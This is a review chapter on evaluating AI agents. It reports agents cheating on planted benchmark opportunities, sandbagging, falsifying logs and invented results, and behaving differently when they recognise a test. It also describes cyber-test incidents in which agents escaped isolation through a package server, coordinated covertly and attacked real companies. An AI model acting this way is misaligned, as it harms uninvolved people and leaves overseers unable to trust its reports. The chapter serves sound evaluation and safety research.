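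Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CheatBench*, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, planted opportunities to cheat in a wide range of tasks. In one task, the agent has to work out where a photograph was taken from what it shows. The photograph's metadata points to a file with the coordinates. Noticing the metadata doesn't count as cheating, but trying to read or use the file does. The researchers tested nine agents in ten categories and gave every category equal weight. These are the rates for four of the agents, in per cent:

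| Agent | Mathematical research | Knowledge work | Board games | Software engineering | Overall (ten categories) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90 | 55 | 25 | 0 | 47 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 95 | 100 | 82 | 0 | 72 |
| Grok 4.7 | 98 | 55 | 100 | 15 | 78 |

Opus 5.5 had the lowest overall rate and Grok 4.7 the highest. The averages hide very uneven behaviour. A tester who looked only at software engineering would have found no cheating by GPT-6 Sol, which cheated in every knowledge-work run. More than half of Opus 5.5's overall rate comes from mathematics. (One of the ten categories, sycophancy, measures how far an agent shifts its estimates towards the user's views, so the overall figure isn't strictly a share of runs.)

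Every task contains a planted opportunity to cheat, so these rates can't be used to estimate how often agents cheat on ordinary benchmarks. They also depend on a judgment about what the user would have wanted. CheatBench seldom forbids the shortcut outright. It sets up a situation, such as a job interview, in which most people would understand that they had to do the work themselves. Phan and colleagues argue that users never list every dishonest route, and that an explicit ban would hint that someone was checking. But an agent might misread the situation, since reading a colleague's file is normal in most offices.

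Small changes in wording greatly affected how often agents cheated. An earlier chess test had asked agents to beat the best chess algorithms. When Phan and colleagues instead asked agents to demonstrate their ability against other players, cheating fell sharply. Reminding agents not to cheat, or to submit their own work, also substantially lowered some agents' cheating rates, though Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when told to do its own work.

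Misunderstanding can't explain every case. When Claude Opus 5 was asked to design a protein, it found a colleague's submission after seven of its own designs had been rejected. Its reasoning summary included the statement that it shouldn't look at the file, but its next action was to read it. Phan and colleagues also report that earlier models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, cheated less on matched tasks even when they found an opportunity. The newer models' higher rates therefore reflect a greater tendency to use shortcuts as well as more skill at finding them. Opus 5.5's low rate suggests that developers can reduce that tendency, at least on tasks like these.

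### Three time horizons for one model

Cheating also makes it harder to measure what an agent can do. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected more cheating than it had with any other public model in the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR scored such runs:

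| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, or about a year and a half of progress at a four-month doubling time.

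A small example shows where the differences come from. Suppose an agent attempts a task ten times. It solves the task honestly in h = 4 runs, fails honestly in f = 2 and gets a pass by cheating in c = 4. Then

- counting cheating as failure gives h / (h + f + c) = 40%
- discarding those runs gives h / (h + f) = 67%
- counting cheating as success gives (h + c) / (h + f + c) = 80%

The first rule measures how often the agent completes the task within the rules. A user who needs honest work would want this figure, but it may understate the agent's ability, because an agent that took a shortcut might have been able to solve the task without it.

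Discarding the runs in which the agent cheated gives an estimate of how often it would succeed if it couldn't cheat, but only if it is equally likely to cheat whether or not it could have solved the task. That is doubtful, since an agent has more reason to look for a shortcut when it is stuck. Discarding the runs also left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, so the confidence interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

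Counting cheating as success shows how often the agent gets a passing score by any means. This is useful for judging how far to trust the grader, but much less useful for judging whether the agent can do the work. In the example, the agent might succeed anywhere from 40% to 80% of the time if it couldn't cheat. No scoring rule can narrow that range, so the tester would have to fix the weakness and run the task again.

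Under all three rules, a run in which METR missed the cheating counts as an honest success. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, so the time horizon contributed little to that conclusion. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the low estimate, 11.3 hours, is about level with Claude Opus 4.6. A reader who saw only that figure could conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was no better at software tasks than the older model, when the figure may partly reflect how often GPT-5.6 Sol broke the rules.

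### When an agent recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A question on its own gives a model few clues, but an agent can explore its environment and may notice a booking system with only a dozen customers, a file left by the evaluation harness or a user who answers every message within a second. The chance of noticing such a clue grows over a long run, as does the chance of an error.

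Recognition matters if it changes what the agent does. Let d be the share of test runs in which the agent recognises the test, b₁ the rate at which it misbehaves in those runs, and b₀ the rate in the others. The tester observes

observed rate = d·b₁ + (1 − d)·b₀

Suppose an agent never misbehaves when it recognises a test, misbehaves 10% of the time when it doesn't, and recognises 90% of tests. The observed rate is 1%, although the rate in real use could be close to 10%. Running more tests of the same kind wouldn't close this gap. If a tester sees no misbehaviour in 300 runs, the usual 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate is about 1%. But if the agent recognised 270 of those runs as tests, only the other 30, which the tester usually can't identify, are evidence of how often it misbehaves when it doesn't recognise a test. The upper limit on that rate is about 10%.

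In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They had trained the models o3 and o4-mini to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness made covert actions less common. They couldn't rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

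By contrast, CheatBench (Phan and colleagues, 2026) found that cheating was no less common in runs where the agent expressed suspicion that the task was a test of its honesty. The study compared runs as they happened and did not try to make agents more or less suspicious. Agents may have been most suspicious in the tasks with the most obvious bait. If cheating was also easiest in those tasks, that would hide a real effect of suspicion. An agent may also recognise a test without writing it down. The two studies measured different behaviour in different models, so they don't contradict each other, but neither supports a general rule that agents behave well when they know they are being watched.

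Knowing that it is being tested can make an agent behave worse. An agent that believes it is in a simulated hacking exercise has reason to think that an attack is harmless and that the tester wants it. Whether awareness improves or worsens behaviour depends on what the agent thinks the test is for, and it can be wrong about this as well as about whether it is being tested.

Testers therefore have trouble telling a well-behaved agent from one that has recognised the test, since both behave well during it. Some testers read the agent's reasoning for signs of suspicion, which works only while the reasoning reflects what drives the agent's behaviour. METR considers it reassuring that OpenAI doesn't train its models against their written reasoning, because such training would encourage them to conceal their intentions. Testers also deliberately raise or lower the agent's awareness of being tested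 and compare the results. Unlike reading the reasoning, this gives evidence of whether that awareness causes the agent to behave differently. CheatBench leaves out explicit bans to try to remove one cue that the agent is being tested. Developers can also monitor agents doing real tasks inside the company.

METR observed substantial situational awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol (knowledge of its own circumstances, including whether it is being tested), along with overt cheating and attempts to conceal misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was so visible. If the next model showed much less of it, METR might become more concerned, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR argues that ordinary pre-release tests can't show whether this has happened, and that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to find out. Better test results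 would suggest that a static predictor had become more accurate, but an agent's results could also improve because it had learned to hide misbehaviour.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, it emerged that agents in three organisations' cyber tests had acted on real systems. In the largest case, OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a software weakness to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI had switched off its product safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they could install software through an internal package server. They found weaknesses in that server and used it to reach the internet and leave each other messages.

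Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used this message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI states in its technical report that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's security team noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion without knowing who was behind it.

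Accounts of the motive changed as the evidence came in. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the models broke in to obtain test solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a way to produce the flag for any task. They had also read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and expected the grader to check whether they had used the intended weakness, so they were looking for a way past that check. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's version of the grader made no such check, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

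Impossible tasks contributed to this. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among them. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join the board. Evaluators raise these budgets to find out what a model can do, so doing this may also increase activity outside the rules. OpenAI found that training had contributed too, because it had sometimes rewarded agents for solutions they reached by probing the systems around a task.

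The incident also undermined the scores. Success rates are calculated as if each run were a separate attempt, but these agents shared answers and tools, which could make some results too high. Some agents also deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which could make their results too low. Agents also tried to falsify the record of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained some falsified material, all on a small scale. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile without knowing which records each team means.

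### Anthropic's and UK AISI's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to real systems, four of which affected the same organisation. The prompts described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company had left the connection open.

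The three models involved behaved differently when they found signs that their targets were real. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company's system but carried on. In two of them, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. It had correctly reasoned that this would be a real attack if the internet was real, but then decided that the environment was staged, partly because the systems' date was 2026. An unreleased research model attacked one company's application and stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic cautions that three incidents aren't a controlled comparison and can't establish that newer models are safer.

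Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a test with 1,000 runs would have about a 4% chance of including one such event, so an ordinary benchmark with a few hundred tasks is unlikely to reveal one. The rate must have been higher in the misconfigured environments, but the review doesn't give a separate figure for them.

UK AISI's tests produced unsanctioned actions far more often. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models on simulated networks. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The 21% isn't a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do so again, because one agent left accounts and instructions in public that later agents found and used, and most of the actions belonged to one connected effort.

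In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases there was no technical barrier to stop the agent and the outcome depended on people being careful.

AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access, so they hadn't escaped from anything. It wanted them to be able to download tools and work as a human attacker would. The developers' filters against misuse were also off. AISI can't say for certain when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

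### Faulty tests or misaligned agents?

The evidence mostly suggests that these agents had not rejected their instructions in favour of goals of their own, although news reports often call them "rogue". Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing its own goal in any of the six runs, and AISI concludes that its agents acted to complete the task they had been set. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, uses the term "genie behavior", which suggests a wish granted too literally.

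Anthropic considers its incidents to be closer to "a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the model's alignment (whether its behaviour matches what people intend). It had told the models to attack and wrongly told them that nothing they could reach was real. This argument has considerable merit, since a person given the same instructions in a hacking exercise might also have attacked the first company with the right name. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall by a factor of more than 100 with the prompts and scaffold it uses in ChatGPT. If so, what happened in July is better evidence of how the models behave in a bare test configuration than of how the product behaves.

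But the configuration explains only how the agents could reach real systems, not why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real. Anthropic itself says the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed. AISI found that errors in its prompts had led some agents to believe there was no permitted solution, but others acted the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. Some of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack, but many recognised in their reasoning that it was out of bounds and joined anyway, which OpenAI calls misaligned behaviour. Anthropic also had an interest in the more favourable explanation, since it used the distinction to contrast its incidents with OpenAI's.

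Both explanations suggest a weakness in the test. A wrong setting in a predictor's test produces a wrong score, but a similar mistake when testing an agent may lead it to attack a company that was not involved.

### Open access or isolation

Testers could reduce this risk by cutting agents off completely, but that makes the test less like real use. Attackers have internet access, and ordinary coding agents need it to install packages or read documentation. Isolation can also make tasks impossible. In May, one of OpenAI's agents was given a spreadsheet task that linked to online files it could not open. It kept looking for another way to get them and tried to break out through the package server. The attempt failed, but the file it left on the server was an early step towards the message boards.

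Giving an agent open access lets a tester see what it would really do, including things the tester hadn't thought of, but those may affect people who never agreed to take part. Removing the safeguards that protect ordinary users increases this risk and makes the results less representative of the product. Testers do this because filters would hide what the model itself can do, which matters if someone steals the model or finds a way around its safeguards.

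AISI now requires testers to justify internet access instead of allowing it by default, and is building controls that permit only the connections a task needs. It is also adding monitoring that can block an action during a run. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face's systems. Restricted access and monitoring both keep some of the test's realism, but an agent that finds most of the internet blocked has another clue that it is being tested.

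Clearer instructions are the easiest precaution. Anthropic thinks its models probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope. AISI had not told its agents to leave real people alone. Evaluators have good reason to include such instructions whenever a mistake could hurt someone. But CheatBench's results suggest that reminders can lower the rate of misconduct a test records, so a test with careful instructions may make an agent look better behaved than it would be with users who don't write them.

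## Working out why an agent succeeded or failed

Investigators learned how agents had reached real companies' systems by reading records of the agents' actions. Developers need the same records to find out why an agent passed or failed a task. When a static predictor gets a question wrong, the mistake is in its one answer. An agent that fails at step 80 may have made its mistake at step 3, received a wrong result from a tool, or faced a task that nobody could pass. A run produces one score at the end, and someone has to work out which of the agent's many actions led to that score. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the credit-assignment problem.

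### The decisive step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the step that caused a failure by asking what would have happened otherwise. Let Z(τ) equal 1 if the run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded. Replace the action at step t with a correct one, keep everything before it, and call the new run τ⁽ᵗ⁾. Step t is a decisive error if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0

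so the run would have succeeded had this step been different. If several steps qualify, the earliest gets the blame.

Under this definition, the actions after the replaced step are also corrected. Taken literally, this means a harmless slip at step 3 would count as decisive even if the error that caused the failure came at step 50, because a run with no mistakes after step 3 would succeed anyway.

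The alternative is to let the agent itself continue from the corrected step. Its behaviour varies between runs, so the answer is then a probability. Let V(h, a) be the chance that the agent completes the task after taking action a with history h. Replacing the action aₜ with a′ₜ changes that chance by

V(hₜ, a′ₜ) − V(hₜ, aₜ)

and the tester has to estimate both terms by running the agent many times from the same point. Detecting a rise from 40% to 60%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power, takes about 95 runs of each version, or 190 for a single step. Testing every step of an 80-step run would take about 15,000 runs. The tester must also restore the environment before each one, which is easy with a mock database and may be impossible with a live website.

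Kapoor and colleagues, who built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), acknowledge that their software can find where agents went wrong but can't show whether fixing an error would have led to success or only to another error. To find out, they would have had to save the state at each of those points and replay the run with the error corrected, which was beyond their budget.

#### Two mistakes in one airline run

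Suppose the airline's customer again wants to move from a Friday flight to a Saturday one. The agent cancels the Friday ticket at step 6 and searches for direct Saturday flights at step 7. They are all full, so at step 8 it tells the customer that nothing is available, even though a connecting flight has free seats. The conversation ends there. The database contains no Saturday booking, so the grader records a failure.

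Most people reading this record would blame the cancellation, which left the customer with no ticket. To test this, the tester restores the run to just before step 6 and makes the agent search before cancelling anything. The agent usually searches only for direct flights again, finds none and leaves the Friday ticket alone. The customer is much better off, but the run still fails because the goal state requires a Saturday booking.

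The tester then restores the original run to just before step 7 and makes the agent include connecting flights. Now 15 of 20 runs succeed, compared with 3 of 20 when the agent repeats its original search. The difference is 60 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 35 to 85. The narrow search caused the failure that the grader recorded, and the cancellation caused the harm to the customer, so the decisive step depends on which outcome the tester asks about. (Five runs failed even after the better search, perhaps because the agent charged the wrong card. A step can be decisive without being the only thing that can go wrong.)

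The same record could also have come from a faulty tool or task. If the agent asked for connecting flights and the search tool left them out, the developer should repair the tool. If Saturday had no free seats, the agent could not have reached the goal state, and the benchmark needs correcting.

### Asking people and models to assign blame

Because such experiments are expensive, researchers usually have someone read the record and identify the step that caused the failure. Zhang, Yin and colleagues' Who&When dataset contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts marked which agent and which step caused each failure. They sometimes had to visit the websites an agent had used to see whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. The work took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure. The experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled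 those by discussion.

The researchers then gave language models the same job. A model either read the whole record at once, read it one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the record contained the mistake. The best method for identifying the agent was right 53.5% of the time, while the best method for identifying the exact step was right 14.2% of the time. On Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, the best method found the right step in only 8.77% of cases.

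The strongest models in the study were from the same generation as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, so newer models may do much better. The figures also measure agreement with experts who had read the runs but not rerun them. In the airline case, an expert might well have blamed the cancellation, and a model that correctly blamed the search would then have been scored as wrong.

### What log analysis is for

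Developers can learn a lot from records without finding a single decisive step. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, define log analysis as the systematic study of an agent's inputs, execution and outputs during a test. They argue that people draw three inferences from a benchmark score, none of which the score alone can support:

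- *From the score to capability.* Shortcuts can make a score too high, and obstacles can make it too low. Researchers at the non-profit Transluce raised results on a cyber test by 10% just by installing missing software packages. UK AISI found that some models had refused its cyber tasks or quietly stopped trying, which the scores recorded as inability.
- *From capability to usefulness.* If most failures come from runs that hit a time limit, a slightly faster agent may score much higher without being much more useful to someone who can wait.
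- *From capability to safe deployment.* A coding agent that makes a syntax error and one that deletes a whole branch of a project both score zero.

Kirgis and colleagues also propose four principles for doing the analysis well:

1. *Decide which inference to check.* Someone looking for deleted databases should try to miss as few as possible, since checking a few false alarms by hand is easy. Someone estimating how a habit affects success has to avoid both kinds of error.
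2. *Make sure the record contains what the question needs.* Nobody can tell whether an agent broke a rule without seeing all of its instructions, which may be split between the benchmark, the scaffold and the model's developer.
3. *Write down how to classify a run, and check the results against people's labels.* The people should label runs that nobody used when writing the rules.
4. *Compare the labels with the outcomes.* If nearly all the cheating happened in runs that failed anyway, it can't have inflated the score much. A claim about causes needs an experiment.

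### Half the tasks in an airline test

To demonstrate the method, Kirgis and colleagues examined the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, using runs by 13 models. They first looked for tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time and tasks on which more capable agents did relatively badly, since either pattern can indicate a fault in the task. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then read the runs alongside the airline's policy and the answer key, and judged whether each failure was the agent's fault. Finally, the researchers checked every task themselves.

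Twenty-five of the 50 tasks had faults. Nine had an answer key that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. In one task, the tool for upgrading a cabin changed only the price. In another, the simulated customer confused the direction of the flight. An agent that failed either task may not have made a mistake.

When the researchers removed the faulty tasks, the average pass^5 (the chance that all five attempts succeed) rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. They conclude that the original benchmark understated pass^5 by nearly 50%, since 20.8 is 48% below 40.0. The two averages imply that pass^5 was only about 1.6% on the 25 faulty tasks, which made up half of the benchmark.

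The 40.0% may still not be the agents' true reliability. The models were told to consider only runs marked as failures, so they could find tasks that were unfairly hard but not tasks that were too easy. An agent that does nothing passes 38% of the original 50 tasks, and some of those are probably among the 25 that remain.

The models were useful assistants here but would have been poor replacements for the researchers. Precision is the share of flagged tasks that were really faulty, and recall is the share of faulty tasks that were flagged:

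| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 66% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 73% | 96% |
| A separate team at Amazon | 24 | 83% | 80% |

The table treats the researchers' labels as correct. GPT-5 missed only two faulty tasks but would have thrown out 12 sound ones. Even the two human teams disagreed about whether nine of the 50 tasks were faulty.

Kirgis and colleagues also used the logs to study why agents failed. In 13 of the remaining tasks, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break company policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in. τ-bench already counts an improper refund as a failure, but readers can't tell from the score that one agent failed in a way customers could learn to exploit. Thirteen tasks are too few to predict how often that would happen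 at a real airline.

### Errors that also appear in successful runs

HAL's records show why labels need comparing with outcomes. Kapoor and colleagues had GPT-5 search 1,634 runs on three benchmarks for particular behaviours. On SciCode, which tests scientific programming, 97.7% of failed runs contained an error in using a tool. A developer reading a few of these would find a tool error nearly every time and might decide to fix the tools first. But 100% of the successful runs contained one too. (Success here means solving at least one part of a task, because agents rarely solved a whole one.)

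Other problems were much more common in failures. On CORE-Bench, the agent violated an explicit instruction in 63% of failed runs and 28% of successful ones. Obstacles in the environment, such as software that wouldn't install, appeared in 40% of failures and 11% of successes. Agents that recovered from an initial failure to find a file or piece of information succeeded 29% of the time, compared with 10% for the others. These differences suggest possible causes but don't establish them. Stronger models may recover and succeed more often, so teaching a weak model to recover might help less than the threefold difference suggests.

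The logs also showed agents taking shortcuts. When one agent on CORE-Bench couldn't get a program to run, it edited the file and typed in invented results. Web agents on AssistantBench came across the benchmark's answers online in eight cases. At least two of these agents did not use the answers they found, which nobody could have learned from their scores.

Some agents made mistakes on τ-bench's airline tasks that would have cost money in real use. Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a $1,000 budget, and Gemini 2.0 Flash refunded $200 instead of $100. Both agents used a scaffold that HAL later excluded, after finding in the logs that its worked examples included tasks from the test. HAL had already spent about $1,000 on those runs. The runs show that agents can make such mistakes, but not how often they would make them in a sound test.

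To check GPT-5's reading, people reviewed 31 to 49 of the runs it had flagged on each of three benchmarks and agreed with 87% to 100% of the flags. They didn't measure recall, because finding everything GPT-5 had missed would have meant reading many long runs in full. The true rates of these behaviours could therefore be higher.

### Judges that favour some agents

Developers also ask models to judge whether a run succeeded. AgentRewardBench (2025) tested such judges on web agents' trajectories that experts had labelled. It found that the judges overestimated success, while fixed rules underestimated it. The experts' labels are also imperfect, since two experts agreed on 89% of the runs they both read.

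A judge that is equally lenient with every agent may still rank them correctly. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) reanalysed the AgentRewardBench data to test whether judges are equally lenient. All 15 automatic evaluators accepted failed runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest of four agents, more often than other agents' failed runs on the same tasks, and accepted failed runs by Llama 3.3, the weakest, less often. Four agents are too few to rule out chance, so Li then tested judges on 35 coding agents that used the same scaffold.

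Each judge read a GitHub issue and an agent's proposed fix, but not the steps the agent took to produce it. GPT-6 Sol typically accepted 40% of fixes that failed the benchmark's tests, and GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash accepted about 66%. On the same tasks, the judges accepted failed fixes from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half, possibly because a stronger agent's wrong fixes look more like correct ones. A separate model disputed the test result for 23% of a sample of failed fixes that most judges had accepted, so some of these fixes may also have been correct.

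This bias can make a new version look better when nothing has improved. Suppose the old and new versions both solve 60% of tasks, and the judge accepts 90% of successes from each. It also accepts 40% of the old version's failures and 60% of the new version's. The judged scores are

old: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 70%

new: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 78%

In one case Li found, the share of fixes that passed the tests fell by 0.4 points after a change to the scaffold and settings of an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. But GPT-5 mini judged the new version 8.0 points better, and GPT-6 Sol judged it 9.6 points better.

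Correcting the new score with error rates measured on the old version makes things worse. The standard correction subtracts the old rate of false acceptance and divides by the gap between the two acceptance rates:

(0.78 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40) = 76%

The same correction gives the old version its true rate of 60%, so the false gain doubles from 8 points to 16. In Li's data, this kind of correction raised the average error in comparisons from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Li recommends checking a sample of both versions' current work instead. With 80 checked tasks, adding the judge's verdicts narrowed the uncertainty by only about 5%, so the judge saved very little checking.

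Reading the whole run doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Li also gave four judges complete τ-bench conversations by two older agents, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the retail tasks, GPT-4o did 9 points worse than Claude according to the database, but one of the judges, GPT-6 Sol, rated it 17.8 points better. This was partly because, under the store's policy, an agent shouldn't call a tool and write to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, and the benchmark's grader doesn't check it. GPT-6 Sol cited the rule for about a third of the successful Claude conversations it rejected. It was arguably applying the policy more faithfully than the grader, but a developer who relied on it to learn which agent completed more requests would have chosen the wrong one.

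#### When the reader is also an agent

A judge with tools can check a claim in an agent's record rather than assume it is true. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines such a judge as one that reaches its verdict through explicit checks, such as opening a file, querying a database or testing another judge's finding. At each step, the judge chooses a check, receives the result and updates its information. It therefore has a trajectory of its own, and a mistake at one step can affect its verdict, just as an agent's mistake can affect the outcome of a task.

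Sometimes the only practical way to search an agent's logs is to use other agents. A person who spent ten seconds on each of the 70,000 messages and files from the Hugging Face incident would need about 195 hours, and would still have to work out how they fitted together. METR's investigators used agents to search the logs for their August 2026 report, and they acknowledged that this method has limitations and biases. Some of the transcripts also contained falsified material, which could mislead people as well as agents.

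Evaluators with incomplete records need a third verdict besides success and failure. *AGENTEVAL* (Gao, 2026), a system for checking agents that alter records, classifies each obligation as satisfied, violated or unresolved. Of 30 completed runs, 23 satisfied their obligations, two violated them and five remained unresolved. All five unresolved runs came from a test in which agents had no trusted answer to a question they needed to ask. A check of the final goal alone counted these runs as failures, although the agents may have been right to wait.

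### What an agent's written reasoning adds

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which can reveal things that their actions don't. Kirgis and colleagues cite a run in which OpenAI's o3 wrote in its reasoning that it should deliberately answer physics questions wrongly, because doing too well would bring a penalty. A tester who saw only the answers would have underestimated its ability in physics. In another run, o3 considered underperforming but then answered honestly, so its answers looked the same as those of a model that had never considered it.

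But the written reasoning is an incomplete record of how the model reached its decision. Most of a model's computation consists of numbers that never become text, and the reason it writes down may not be the one that determined its action. In the protein-design task described earlier, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't read a colleague's file and then read it. Testers can check whether a stated reason mattered by deleting or changing it and letting the model continue. If the model still takes the same action over many runs, the reason probably wasn't needed.

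*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) scores a model's reasoning and its action separately. The researchers cut recorded runs just before a risky decision and had 20 models write the next thought and action. Models that recognised the risk acted more safely on average, but recognising it didn't guarantee a safe action. A monitor that checked only whether the reasoning recognised the risk would therefore have approved some unsafe actions.

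The researchers also changed one feature of a situation at a time. When they removed the chance for someone to review an action before it took effect, 52.3% of the cases in which a model had acted safely became unsafe. Studying what influences a single decision this way takes little compute, because the model doesn't have to finish the task. But some of those cases might have become unsafe on a second run even with nothing changed, since the comparison includes only cases where the model acted safely the first time. The method also can't show whether the decision would have altered the final outcome.

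An agent also describes its work in its final message, and a confident message might fool a judge. Li tested this by randomly showing judges either a proposed fix alone or the fix with the agent's final message. The message changed the rate at which judges accepted failed fixes by no more than 1.5 points in either direction, and none of the changes was statistically significant. At least for these judges and coding tasks, the agents' final messages don't explain the large errors.

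Outsiders often can't read an agent's full reasoning. Companies such as OpenAI give customers a summary, partly to stop competitors from copying their models. A summary may leave out the one sentence showing that the agent had detected it was being tested, and readers can't tell. Outside evaluators therefore depend on the developer for some of the evidence they most need.

### Looking inside a single step

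Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, can provide evidence that doesn't depend on what the model writes. As a model processes text, it represents it as long lists of numbers. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read information from those numbers:

P(feature is present) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of numbers at one point in the model, w and b are values learned from examples, and σ turns the result into a probability. In the airline case, a probe might show whether the model represented the possibility of a connecting flight when it chose its search. Okcu and colleagues decoded information from a model's internal activity in this way and showed that its moves in a maze were worse than that information allowed. This helps distinguish cases where a model lacks information from cases where it has the information but doesn't use it.

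A successful probe shows that information is present in the model's internal activations, but not that the model used it. To test whether the model used it, researchers change those activations and see whether the action changes. *Behavior Beyond Text* changed the signal associated with refusal and found that a weak signal only partly explained why most of the models made unsafe tool calls.

Methods for explaining a model's internal computation are much harder to apply to a whole trajectory than to a single output. An agent that calls its model 100 times and writes 500 tokens each time produces 50,000 tokens, each from a separate computation. Much of the chain of causes also runs outside the model. When an airline agent cancels a reservation, it changes a database, which changes a later search result, which changes the agent's next decision. An explanation of the model's activity at one step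 includes none of this. Researchers have no established method for combining explanations of single steps into an explanation of a run, and outsiders usually lack the access to a commercial model's internals needed to attempt it. For now, the most practical approach may be to rerun the agent to find a few important steps, then apply these methods only to those.

### Does the route matter if the outcome is right?

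A benchmark is supposed to predict what an agent will do elsewhere, so it matters how the agent passed. If a coding agent copied a fix from the project's saved history, its success is weak evidence of how it would do on a project where nobody has written the fix yet. Kirgis and colleagues consider the objection that "a win is a win", which holds that an unforeseen shortcut is itself a sign of ability and that evaluators can test separately for costly or dangerous actions. They reply that the objection confuses evaluation with deployment. In deployment, a customer who receives the right ticket may not care how the agent booked it.

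The reply is convincing when the test differs from real use, as it nearly always does. It is weaker for an airline that has already measured bookings, mistaken refunds and complaints over many thousands of its own calls. Kirgis and colleagues also go too far when they call log analysis the only way to verify that a test measures what it is meant to measure. Running an agent that does nothing exposed a serious fault in τ-bench without anyone reading a log, and a tester can learn whether a shortcut mattered by removing it and rerunning the task.

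A more practical objection is that log analysis relies on model judges, which also need evaluating. Kirgis and colleagues answer that looking for a specific behaviour in a record is much easier than acting well over thousands of steps. In HAL's checks, people agreed with most of what the model flagged, which supports this answer for concrete behaviours. Results from Who&When and Li's study are far less encouraging when a model is asked which step caused a failure or which agent is better. An evaluator therefore has more reason to trust a model's answer to "Did the agent charge a card the customer hadn't chosen?" than its answer to "Why did the agent fail?"

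## How far test results carry over to real use

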